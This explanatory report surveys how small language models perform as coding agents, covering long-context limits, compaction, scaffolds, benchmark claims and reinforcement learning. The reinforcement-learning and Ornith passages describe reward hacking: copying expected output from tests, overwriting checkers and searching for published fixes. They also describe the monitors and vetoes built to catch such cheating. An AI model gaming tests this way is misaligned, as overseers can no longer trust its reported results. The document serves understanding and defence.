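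### From one planted fact to many

A model's *effective context* is the longest input on which it performs nearly as well as it does on short ones. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly with 4,000 tokens of text, 88% with 64,000 and 50% with 128,000. Its effective context is between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, even if its maker advertises a million. Effective context depends on the task and on how large a drop in accuracy the tester accepts.

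In the oldest common test, a model must answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. This is now too easy, with most current models scoring above 98% according to the *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026). RULER, from 2024, added tasks that involve finding several hidden facts, following a chain of references, or combining information from many places. *MIRAGE* (2026) cites RULER as evidence that effective context is often far shorter than the advertised window. NoLiMa, from 2025, removed the matching words between the question and the hidden fact. For example, if the text mentions that Anna lives beside the Eiffel Tower and the question is who has been to Paris, searching for "Paris" doesn't help.

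Two harder tests are now common. MRCR hides several similar items in a long conversation, and the model has to work out which one a question refers to. AA-LCR has 100 questions that require reasoning across several long documents. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, combined both with seven other tests and ran 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Their scores average performance over a range of lengths:

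| Model | 8K to 128K tokens | 8K to 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.8 | 68.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 71.0 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, no reasoning | 63.1 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 33.4 | 24.5 |

The last model, the only small one, loses 27% of its score when the range extends to a million tokens, close to the average of 24% for all 26 models. Claude Opus 4.6 loses 9%. Most of the gap between the two models therefore already exists at moderate lengths. Some of it comes from the small model's age and lack of reasoning. Reasoning added 8 points to the largest Qwen model's score in the first column. Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of texts that exceeded a model's window, so a short window also lowers a model's score in the second column.

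Average scores hide large differences between skills. GPT-5.2's score on MRCR fell from 88 to 47 when the range of context lengths grew to a million tokens, but its score on learning a task from examples in the text stayed at 98.

### Thousands of small operations

Agents often have to do more with a long text than answer one question about it. In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) gave open models long lists of records to process with simple operations. The tasks included adding up numbers, sorting identifiers, looking up words in a dictionary, and rearranging or filling in tables. The stated context lengths count input and output together, so at 128,000 tokens a model reads about 65,000 and must write about 61,000.

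| Model | Correct records, 4K | Correct records, 128K | Faultless documents, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.9% | 55.4% | 41 of 240 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 88.3% | 44.1% | 11 of 240 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | | 41.1% | 2 of 240 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (120B) | 71.1% | 13.8% | 0 of 240 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 71.9% | 3.6% | 0 of 240 |

Another small model, Olmo 3.1 32B, dropped from 41.9% to 8.3% by 32,000 tokens, the longest input it could handle. On average, accuracy fell by 62.8% between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. At full length, the share of records the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model got right was only 3 percentage points higher than the 35-billion-parameter model's.

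The models mostly performed the right operation but lost track of their position in the input. On the sorting task, they often wrote a correctly sorted list of the wrong identifiers. Removing the line numbers from the input reduced accuracy by 64% on sorting and 66% on dictionary look-ups. The scoring exaggerates this effect, because without numbers a single skipped line makes every later line count as wrong. Willette and colleagues recommend numbering the items and splitting long jobs into short pieces.

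The test excludes frontier models because closed models often declined the task or stopped early in trial runs. The researchers also switched reasoning off or to its lowest setting, which probably made the results worse. An agent would do better to write a short script to sort the lines, but a script can't do the work if each record calls for judgement, as when an agent sorts a mailbox.

### An errand from last week

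An agent that keeps one long history for all its tasks has to pick out the relevant part. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split each of 56 web tasks into two parts. After the first part, such as finding hotels near an airport, they inserted records of unrelated tasks into the agent's history, then asked for the second part, such as finding restaurants near "that airport".

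Without the inserted records, the agents succeeded 40 to 50% of the time. With long histories, success fell below 10% for some models. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7%, while o4-mini, the only model that reasoned before acting, fell from 46.2% to 21.2%. Agents typically repeated the same steps or carried on with the last inserted task. The set-up made the second mistake more likely, because the agent started on the web page where that task had ended.

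Chung and colleagues tested four models, all of them now old and none of them small. Their result still suggests that each unrelated job should start with an empty context. Asking the model to summarise the relevant history before each action led to only modest improvements in three of the four models.

### Sixteen layers that remember everything

Qwen3.8-27B's design limits exact recall in a different way. Only the 16 layers with a growing cache let the model go back to any earlier token. The other 48 use Gated DeltaNet, which stores what it has read in a table of fixed size. In the simplest kind of layer with such a table, each token adds the product of its key k and value v to the table S:

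S(t) = S(t−1) + k(t) v(t)ᵀ.

A similar key can later retrieve roughly the same value, but the additions interfere with one another as they accumulate. *HydraHead* (2026) explains that Gated DeltaNet deals with this by letting outdated associations fade as it stores new ones. This keeps the table the same size, but the layer has to lose some of the information it stored earlier.

The saving is large. If all 64 layers kept a growing cache of the same kind, the full native context would take 68.7 GB instead of 17.2 GB. The tables of the 48 other layers together take

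48 layers × 48 heads × 128 × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 75 MB,

as much as the cache for 1,152 tokens.

How much recall the model loses is less certain. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) describes the fixed size of linear attention's memory as a fundamental limit on recalling which items belong together, and full attention layers as the way to overcome it. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), recall improved as the share of full attention layers grew. It levelled off close to the recall of a model with only full attention when that share reached about a quarter, the same as in Qwen3.8-27B. However, the study tested no models larger than 1.3 billion parameters.

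*Staying on Task* can't show how fixed-size memory affects accuracy either. The Qwen3.5 models, which share Qwen3.8-27B's basic design, and Falcon-H1 34B all combine attention with a fixed-size memory, but their accuracy at 128,000 tokens ranges from 4% to 44%. Isolating the memory's effect would require training the same large model with and without the fixed-size memory layers.

### Dropping old tool output

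The simplest way to keep the context short is to replace old tool output with a placeholder. In the 100-step example, if 84% of each step is tool output and the scaffold keeps only the last ten outputs, the context holds

90 × 320 + 10 × 2,000 = 48,800 tokens

instead of 200,000. It still grows, but it would take more than 750 steps to fill Qwen3.8-27B's native window.

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared this method with summaries on SWE-bench Verified. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost of an attempt:

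| Model | Full history | Old output dropped | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Both methods usually halved the cost. The only clear changes in success rate were drops for Gemini. An agent that has lost an old output can often open the file or run the test again, but it can't recover a web page that has since changed.

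### Summaries

When the context is nearly full, most coding scaffolds ask the model to summarise its work so far and then continue from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that Codex does this the same way for a frontier model and a small local one, and that Codex warns users that repeated summaries can make the model less accurate.

*Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (VG and PS, 2026) tested the use of summaries with Qwen3.8-27B. VG and PS work for the company that makes the summarising software. They gave the model a window of 49,429 tokens, about half of what fits on a 24 GB card, and ran 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice with summaries and twice without. In pairs of runs long enough to trigger a summary, success rose from 42 of 102 without summaries to 54 of 102 with them. Success hardly changed in shorter pairs. Total token use was about the same with and without summaries.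 The result is only just statistically significant, and the 40 tasks added later to check it showed a similar gain that was not significant by itself.

In 102 of the 200 runs without summaries, the model used up the rest of the context window reasoning about a single step, typically with a history of less than 20,000 tokens. The history itself rarely overflowed the window. Summaries helped by leaving more room for reasoning, so they had to come early. In a smaller test, summarizing at 24,000 tokens seemed to help, but with a threshold of 48,000 most runs ended before the first summary. A limit on reasoning per step might also have helped, but the runs had none.

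Summaries also take time, with a median of 161 seconds each on data-centre hardware and probably longer on a home graphics card. When each task was limited to 45 minutes, summaries no longer helped, and the model solved 59 of 120 tasks with them and 63 without.

Shortening the history can help very small models even when the full history fits in the context window. On questions about recorded agent sessions, the 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2.5 answered 17.6% correctly with up to 32,000 tokens of history and 24.7% when the scaffold simply cut the history to 16,000. With an earlier version of the company's software, which condenses the history and retrieves relevant passages, it answered 33.5% correctly in the same 16,000 tokens. But when the questions were laid out differently, that version did no better than simply cutting the history.

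### Which instructions disappear

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested frontier models on tasks that last for hours. No compaction method beat ordinary summaries. On ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program without seeing its source code, the instructions include three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of these rules, and the tenth left out about two. GPT-5.3-Codex left out far more of the rules than Claude Opus 4.6.

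In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' requests for features but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can see from its files what it has built, but not that the user said not to touch the database. For unattended work, this loss may matter more than a few points on a benchmark. A scaffold can guard against it by repeating the user's instructions word for word after every summary.

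The quality of the summariser matters too. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 on PaperBench, a test of replicating research papers. Claude Opus 4.6's score stayed about the same. Small models that must summarise their own work may therefore perform worse, although Haiku was summarising for other models here.

### Notes and sub-agents

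In Salle and colleagues' tests, saving the full history to a file before each summary did not improve results, and GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score dropped from 0.38 to about 0.24. The file in principle preserves everything, but an agent has to know that something is missing before it will look for it. Notes that the scaffold puts back into the context avoid this problem, as the reminders did in the earlier bookkeeping test, but a short note contains only what its writer expected to matter.

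Some scaffolds leave these decisions to the model. *CTXAgent* (2026) cites a method that, with open models, performed as well as summarizing at fixed intervals and cost 30 to 70% less. It also cites a test in which models edited their own context as a file. Current frontier models did better this way than with several established methods, but a 9-billion-parameter model had limited ability to do it.

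Sub-agents such as Terminus-4B also keep the main context short, and in the earlier tests they did so without lowering the success rate. However, the only information that passes between the two agents is the main agent's request and the sub-agent's report. Salle and colleagues left it to future work to compare sub-agents with summaries in the same scaffold, so it is unclear which would work better for a small model.

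## How much can a better scaffold make up for a smaller model?

A better scaffold can raise a small model's score by 20 points or more if the old one lacked a tool the model needed or let it get stuck in a loop. Frontier models also benefit from better scaffolds, but they tend to gain less than small models on bug fixing, which narrows the gap between them, and more on open-ended projects, which widens it. The most striking result for a small model, 90% on SWE-bench Verified, depends on software that outsiders can't inspect.

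### Forcing a valid tool call

A scaffold can't execute a tool call that names a missing tool or breaks the expected format. Constrained decoding prevents such errors by blocking, at each token, every continuation that would break the format:

1. The scaffold describes each tool in a schema, which lists its name, its arguments and their types.
2. The software that runs the model converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are valid.
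3. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could continue the text without breaking a rule. Qwen3.6-27B has about 248,000 tokens to check, so programs such as Outlines and XGrammar do much of this work in advance.
4. The software gives every other token a probability of zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1 again.
5. The model picks one of the allowed tokens, and the process repeats until the call is complete.

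If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the model's own probability for token t, the new probability of an allowed token is

p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(s) over all s in A).

Suppose an agent working on the date-reading bug has three tools: `read_file`, `run_tests` and `edit_file`. It has written `{"tool": "` and must now name one. If each name is a single token, the probabilities might be:

| Next token | Model's probability | With the constraint |
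|---|---|---|
| `open_file` | 50% | 0% |
| `read_file` | 30% | 60% |
| `run_tests` | 15% | 30% |
| `edit_file` | 5% | 10% |

Constrained decoding stops the agent from calling tools that don't exist, which it would otherwise do half the time. But when the agent should run the tests, it still picks the wrong tool 70% of the time. Its arguments can be valid but wrong too. The grammar only requires the file path to be a string, so it accepts `src/date.py` even if the file is called `src/dates.py`. The model can also run out of output tokens before it finishes the call. And if the schema has no option to ask a question or stop, the model has to call a tool even when none is suitable.

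Raschka gave three small models five questions each about which tool to call, and they failed 11 of the 15. The models chose the wrong tool in eight failures and gave wrong or incomplete arguments in two. The other failure was invalid JSON, the format of the calls, and it is the only one that constrained decoding could have prevented.

Format errors can matter much more for the smallest models. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in mini-SWE-agent, which expects every reply to contain a command in a marked block. Repeated format errors ended 15 of 18 runs with the smallest Qwen3.5 model tested and 16 of 18 with the largest, but none with IBM's 3.7-billion-parameter Granite 4.2. Constraining their output could have forced the Qwen models to produce the block, but the command inside might still have been useless.

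### Does a strict format harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) found that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. On classification tasks, though, a strict format sometimes helped. One cause of the worse reasoning was that GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes filled in the answer field before the reasoning field, so its reasoning couldn't influence the answer.

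Will Kurt of .txt, the company behind Outlines, replied in *Say What You Mean* (2024) that the prompts for the two conditions were not comparable. He reran three of the reasoning tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with better-matched prompts, and the constrained answers were slightly more accurate. His company sells this technology, but Geng and colleagues (2025), who built JSONSchemaBench, also found small gains.

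These findings are compatible if the harm comes mainly from making the model answer before it has reasoned. A scaffold can avoid this by letting the model reason freely and constraining only the tool call that follows. But all of these experiments used short questions, so they are weak evidence about long agent runs.

Some current small models hardly need the constraint. When Mavrin asked gpt-oss-20b to call particular tools by name, every call was valid JSON, although the gpt-oss models had trouble with something else.

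### Giving a model the tools it knows

In published logs, the larger gpt-oss-120b called a tool named `apply_patch` 860 times, although the scaffold had no such tool. It had evidently learned to edit files this way in training. Constrained decoding would have blocked these calls and made the model choose a less familiar tool. Mavrin instead gave gpt-oss-20b the missing tool, and the errors stopped.

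Mavrin identified the other tools the model tends to call by prompting it with none defined and recording which ones it tried to use. Mavrin's scaffold also sends messages in the format used in the model's training instead of converting them to a more common one. With these tools and this message format, gpt-oss-20b solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, nearly matching OpenAI's published 60.7%. The larger gpt-oss-120b scores only 26% on the official leaderboard with a generic scaffold. The right scaffold therefore reproduced the performance OpenAI had measured but did not improve on it.

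*How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM* (Sukhareva, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a developer tried to reproduce Qwen3.6-27B's published score of 53.5% on SWE-bench Pro. With only a command line, the model scored about 28%. It scored 50.7% after the developer added a tool that replaces one piece of text in a file with another.

Removing tools can also help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case at the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. With fewer tools, the model has fewer wrong choices available. But removing a tool can also make a simple action difficult, as happened with one of the scaffolds in Wang and Huang's tests.

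### Five scaffolds on one graphics card

Wang and Huang ran 18 office and coding tasks with each combination of five scaffolds and four models on a Windows computer with an 8 GB graphics card. A program checked the files that each run left behind and gave a score from 0 to 1. A run that exceeded its time limit scored zero. These are the averages:

| Parameters | Mingbird | pi | goose | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
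|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 3.7 billion (Granite) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

The smallest model did about as well in Mingbird as a model six times its size did in OpenCode. But when Wang and Huang repeated the smallest model's runs in Mingbird, its averages were only 0.50 and 0.43. They also wrote Mingbird themselves, for small models on Windows, while goose and OpenCode were made for large models and Unix-style systems. Mingbird's lead over pi at 3.7 billion parameters is too small to be meaningful.

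One task shows why the smallest model did so badly in pi, which has only four tools and none for listing a folder. The model tried a shell command, but it wrote the path in Unix style without quotation marks, and the command failed. It issued folder-listing commands 274 times, almost all identical, until the context was full. The same model also got stuck in Mingbird, which has a tool for listing folders, but that scaffold blocked the repeated call and shortened the context, and the model went on to score 0.79.

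Wang and Huang then switched off only Mingbird's rule against repeated calls. The smallest model's average fell by 0.41, and on eight of the 18 tasks it no longer produced any of the required files. They ran each task only once in each condition, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But no task changed in the opposite direction, so this simple rule seems to make a real difference to a very weak model.

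A better scaffold seems to help less as small models get larger. Most of Mingbird's lead over pi disappeared by 4.7 billion parameters, because pi's average rose from 0.17 to 0.89. Someone already using pi would have gained more from a larger model than from a new scaffold.

### Checking before finishing

Of the 357 usable runs in this test, 127 produced none of the required files, and 85 of those 127 ended normally. Mingbird therefore prevents the model from finishing until several checks pass, including checks that the files exist and that the agent has completed its plan.

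The evidence on how much these checks help is mixed. Wang and Huang's earlier paper, *Mingbird* (2026), ran 18 tasks three times in each condition and found that switching off five of the six checks lowered the score by 0.15 points. In the later study, switching off all six made no clear difference at any model size. The largest change was a drop of 0.12 at 1.9 billion parameters, where three tasks ended without any files, compared with none when the checks were on. At 4.7 billion parameters, the effect was close to zero.

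A plausible explanation is that the checks help models that often stop early but could finish the work if made to continue. They don't help a model that is stuck or one that already finishes the job. The quality of the checks also matters, since a check that a file exists would not have caught a fastText model that was in the right folder but had an accuracy of only 0.5.

### Plans and sub-agents

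In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested two large models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on ProgramBench, the program-rebuilding test. Tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 and 3.5 points. Written plans helped only slightly.

Sub-agents helped only when their jobs were specific to the task. Sub-agents that studied the original program, compared it with the copy and reviewed the final version raised the two models' scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points. Sub-agents with general roles, such as "architecture design", lowered both models' scores.

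The full scaffold seems to have helped agents choose how much to investigate. While rebuilding jq, a program for processing JSON, an agent in the plain scaffold ran the original 133 times, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. With the full scaffold, it ran the original 43 times, and its copy passed 68%. On a calendar program, trial runs rose from 3 to 45, and the share of tests passed rose from 62% to 75%.

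None of this shows that a small model would gain as much from planning its own work and delegating parts of it. Terminus-4B worked well as a sub-agent, but a frontier model did the planning.

### The claim of 90% on SWE-bench Verified

The 90.0% that the researcher mrguo6221 reported on Qwen's page for Qwen3.6-27B came from runs in Claude Code. These are the main results for the model, in per cent:

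| Scaffold | Tester | Score |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | mrguo6221 | 67.8 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Vals AI | 70.0 |
| Internal scaffold with a command line and file editing | Qwen | 77.2 |
| Qwen Code with a custom proxy | mrguo6221 | 85.4 to 87.4 |
| Claude Code with a custom proxy | mrguo6221 | 88.0 to 90.0 |

The low starting point is credible, since Vals AI got a similar score. The researcher used Qwen's own 8-bit version of the model without further training, but changed the software around it. That software included Claude Code and an unpublished proxy that passes messages between Claude Code and the model.

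The agent had one attempt at each task, with a few exceptions. mrguo6221 reran 13 tasks after crashes in the scaffold or proxy, and six then succeeded. Another four passed once their tests could reach a real website they depended on. Rerunning a task is fair if the crash had nothing to do with the model, but it gives the model a second attempt if the model's own output caused the crash. These exceptions account for at most 2 points, so they can't explain the rise from 67.8%.

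A leak could explain more of the result. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that an agent on that related benchmark can find a published fix in the project's saved history or on GitHub. The Center hid the history and blocked GitHub. mrguo6221 mentions neither precaution in the announcement. There is no evidence that the agent found fixes this way or saw the hidden tests, but the published patches and test reports can't rule it out because they show only that the patches pass.

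mrguo6221 answered suspicions of cheating by replacing Claude Code with Qwen Code and still got at least 85.4%, so the result doesn't depend on Claude Code. But both runs used the same proxy, so the test doesn't measure what the proxy contributed. The proxy's author offers to show the code to the benchmark's official reviewers.

No one seems to have independently replicated this result, so for now 77.2% is the safer figure for Qwen3.6-27B in a good scaffold. The result also matters less now that Qwen3.8-27B has scored 86.0% in Vals AI's run with the simple mini-SWE-agent.

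### Qwen Code, Codex and Claude Code

Raschka tested whether a model works best in its own maker's scaffold, using five small coding tasks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved four in Qwen Code and all five in both Codex and Claude Code. Five tasks are far too few to rank the scaffolds, since a model with a 90% chance of solving each task would solve all five 59% of the time and exactly four 33% of the time. Raschka adds that his tests checked only whether the code worked, not its quality.

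The differences in token use were clearer. Claude Code used about twice as many tokens as Codex, and the capable models used similar amounts within the same scaffold. Most of Claude Code's tokens were input, because it kept resending earlier messages and file contents to the model. In one 25-turn run, the model read 578,000 tokens and wrote 4,500. For a user with a slow graphics card, a scaffold that solves the same tasks with half the tokens may be the better choice.

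On longer tasks, the choice of scaffold can affect success as well. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026) reports single runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, along with published scores for GPT-5. With Vals AI's result for Terminus 2 added, the scores in per cent are:

| Scaffold | GPT-5 | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 49.6 | 34.8 |
| OpenHands | 41.5 | 24.7 |
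| Terminus 2 | 35.2 | 44.9 |
| pi | | 42.7 |

GPT-5 leads Qwen by 15 points in Codex but trails it by 10 in Terminus 2. The conditions differed, since Qwen ran at 4 bits in Codex and pi and at 8 bits in OpenHands, and malformed calls and template faults hurt its Codex runs. But no single scaffold is neutral between the two models. GPT-5's best result is 5 points higher than Qwen's.

### Do frontier models gain as much?

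In that table, GPT-5's scores vary by 14 points across scaffolds and Qwen3.6-27B's by 20, so the choice of scaffold affects both models a good deal. In AgentScope's test, Claude Opus 4.6 was only slightly less sensitive to the scaffold than Qwen3.6-27B, but much less sensitive than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

Other tests of strong models mostly found that changing the scaffold had little effect. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), switching scaffolds changed the best-of-three scores of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code by at most 0.035. *BankerToolBench* (2026) reports only modest effects on the quality of two frontier models' work, though running times changed substantially.

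A badly matched scaffold can greatly reduce a strong model's performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites tests on a subset of SWE-bench Verified in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12% with the same change.

A more elaborate scaffold seems to narrow the gap between weaker and stronger models on some tasks and widen it on others. Hu and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with the more elaborate OpenCode on ten large models. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode added about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model and 2.7 for the strongest, so the gap between them shrank by about 3 points. On ProgramBench and on a set of varied tasks built around existing projects, only the stronger models consistently did better in OpenCode, so the gap grew. The weakest DeepSeek model gained little even on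 bug fixing, perhaps because it couldn't use OpenCode's extra features.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested the prediction that frontier models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Wang and Huang reported the opposite, and on the harder questions the most capable model gained the most.

The scaffold also affects how agents fail. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds and found that the main types of failure depended on the scaffold in the same way for both models. Agents in goose failed mainly through poor reasoning, those in OpenHands through weak checking or taking too many turns, and those in OpenCode by idling until time ran out. Someone whose small model loops or stops early may therefore be able to fix the problem by changing the scaffold, before looking for a better model.

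### Workflows written in advance

A scaffold can go further and take most decisions away from the model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., NVIDIA, 2025) argues for this kind of design on the grounds that most calls an agent makes to its model are narrow and repetitive, such as extracting a date from a message or filling in a form. Small models can handle these calls at much lower cost, and developers can train one for each kind of call, so a larger model is needed only for the rest.

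On software tasks, a fixed workflow helped GPT-4o by supplying a plan that the model could not reliably make for itself. Agentless, a scaffold from 2024, has the model find the faulty code, write several possible fixes and test them, always in that order. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 38.8% on SWE-bench Verified in Agentless and 23.2% in SWE-agent, which lets the model choose each step.

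The objection to a fixed workflow is that its author did the planning in advance, so the plan covers only what the author foresaw. Finding, fixing and testing is a good plan for almost any bug report, but it helps little with rebuilding an unknown program or setting up a server after an installation has failed in an unfamiliar way. Hu and colleagues' results support this objection, because extra structure on open-ended projects helped mainly the models that were already strong. Better models can also do without a fixed workflow, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified while choosing its own steps in mini-SWE-agent.

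For a job that rarely changes, such as checking a backup every night, a fixed workflow is probably the best way to use a small model. But a fixed workflow can't handle events it wasn't designed for. If it covers 98% of nights, the chance of getting through a 30-night month without an unforeseen case is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. In the other 45% of months, the small model has to handle at least one case without the workflow or escalate it.

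## What does reinforcement learning in agent environments add?

In 2025, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from about 24% to 42%. The method lets a model practise on tasks and reinforces what it did in successful attempts. Much of the gain seems to come from the model more reliably solving tasks it could already solve occasionally, and the evidence that it learns to solve new tasks is weak. Training the same model to imitate a larger one produced a higher score, 49.5%, for much less money.

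### Eight attempts at one task

A common form of this training is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). On a coding task it works like this:

1. The training system makes several copies of the task's container, say eight, and the model makes one attempt in each. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
2. A test suite checks each container at the end. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
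3. The system calculates each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group.
4. The system adjusts the weights slightly. What the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and what it wrote in attempts with a negative advantage becomes less likely. Tool output doesn't count, because the model didn't write it.
5. The updated model moves on to other tasks.

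If attempt i earns the reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been 2.65, so each success has more influence on the model's update when successes are rare.

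If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing, even if one attempt was a single line away from a solution. Eight successes teach nothing either. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that a group of g attempts contains both a success and a failure is

1 − p^g − (1 − p)^g.

| Chance of success per attempt | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 64 |
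|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 25% | 90% | 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 99.9% |

A model that almost never succeeds learns little from most of its practice. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about weak starting models, and its comparison of two models built on Qwen3-8B illustrates it. SkyRL-8B, which was trained without a teacher, scores 9.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while the paper's own SERA-8B, which learned by imitating a stronger model, scores 31.7%.

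Larger groups of attempts help, but 64 attempts take eight times as much compute as eight. Developers can also begin with easier tasks, or first teach the model by imitation until it succeeds often enough to learn from practice. *Orchard* (2026) describes a coding agent trained first on examples from a stronger model and then with reinforcement learning.

### Long tasks make practice harder

GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. Suppose an agent working on the date-reading bug reads the test, finds the fault and makes the right edit, but then damages another file. The attempt fails, and the update discourages the good steps along with the bad one. Good steps appear more often in successful attempts, so these errors in credit average out over many attempts, but longer tasks require more of them. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026),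 a survey, covers StepPO, which optimises single steps instead of whole attempts.

The environments are also slow, since an agent has to wait for real programs to install, build and run. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used 1,024 attempts per batch, 64 at each of 16 tasks, and allowed up to 200 turns per attempt. If the system waits for the slowest attempt before every update, graphics cards sit idle. It can instead update the model while long attempts are still running, but then the model changes slightly partway through those attempts.

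The worst problem may be reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. It might copy the expected output from a test file or overwrite the function that checks its answer. GRPO amplifies such tricks. If one of eight attempts succeeds by cheating and the rest fail without cheating, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of 2.65. Poolside's coding model hacked its reward during training by searching online for published fixes.

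Some models learn reward hacking more easily than others. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to transfer hacking from one problem to another. OpenAI's gpt-oss models transferred it much more readily in experiments with supervised training.

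### Two models from 2025

SkyRL-Agent and DeepSWE-Preview both started from Qwen3-32B. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-32B scores 24.4% on SWE-bench Verified, SkyRL-Agent 39.4% and DeepSWE-Preview 42.2%. These gains of 15 and 18 points are approximate, because not all the scores come from the same tester and scaffold.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports that DeepSWE-Preview learned only by reinforcement learning, with no examples from a stronger model. This was possible because the model could already solve a quarter of such tasks before training, so many groups of attempts would include both successes and failures.

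According to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, the training covered 4,500 tasks and took six days on 64 H100s (data-centre graphics cards), or 384 GPU-days. The model card, Agentica's *DeepSWE-Preview*, mentions 200 training steps. If these took the whole six days, they averaged about 43 minutes each.

### Qwen's environments and Ornith's scaffolds

Qwen's project page says Qwen3.5 was trained with reinforcement learning "scaled across million-agent environments" and on progressively more complex tasks. The phrase could mean a million environments or environments with very many agents, and Qwen does not make the claim specifically for Qwen3.8-27B. The page describes Qwen3.8 as better at planning and at handling feedback from its environment. More or better practice in agent environments could explain that improvement, but so could new data or other kinds of training.

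Ornith-1.0, released in June 2026, allows a closer comparison. DeepReinforce built it by further training Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models for agentic coding. The family has four sizes, from 9 to 397 billion parameters, and all but the largest count as small.

Unusually, the model learns to write part of its own scaffold. According to noze, an Italian software company, each training step has two stages. The model first reads the task and its previous scaffold, and proposes an improved scaffold with its own rules for memory, errors and the order of work. It then attempts the task using that scaffold. The reward applies to both stages, so the model learns which scaffolds lead to successful attempts.

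A model that writes its own scaffold has extra opportunities to cheat, and noze describes three defences. The model can't change the tools, the environment or the isolation of the tests. A monitor gives zero reward to any attempt that tries to read withheld files or alter the tests. A separate language model can veto successes that look like cheating. To save time, the system updates the model while attempts are still running, and it gives less weight to tokens generated by outdated versions of the model.

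ornith-ai's *Ornith 1.0 35B*, the maker's model card, compares the 35-billion-parameter version with two Qwen models of the same size:

| Test | Ornith-1.0-35B | Gain over Qwen3.5-35B | Gain over Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Terminus 2 | 64.2 | 22.8 | 11.7 |
| NL2Repo | 34.6 | 14.1 | 5.2 |
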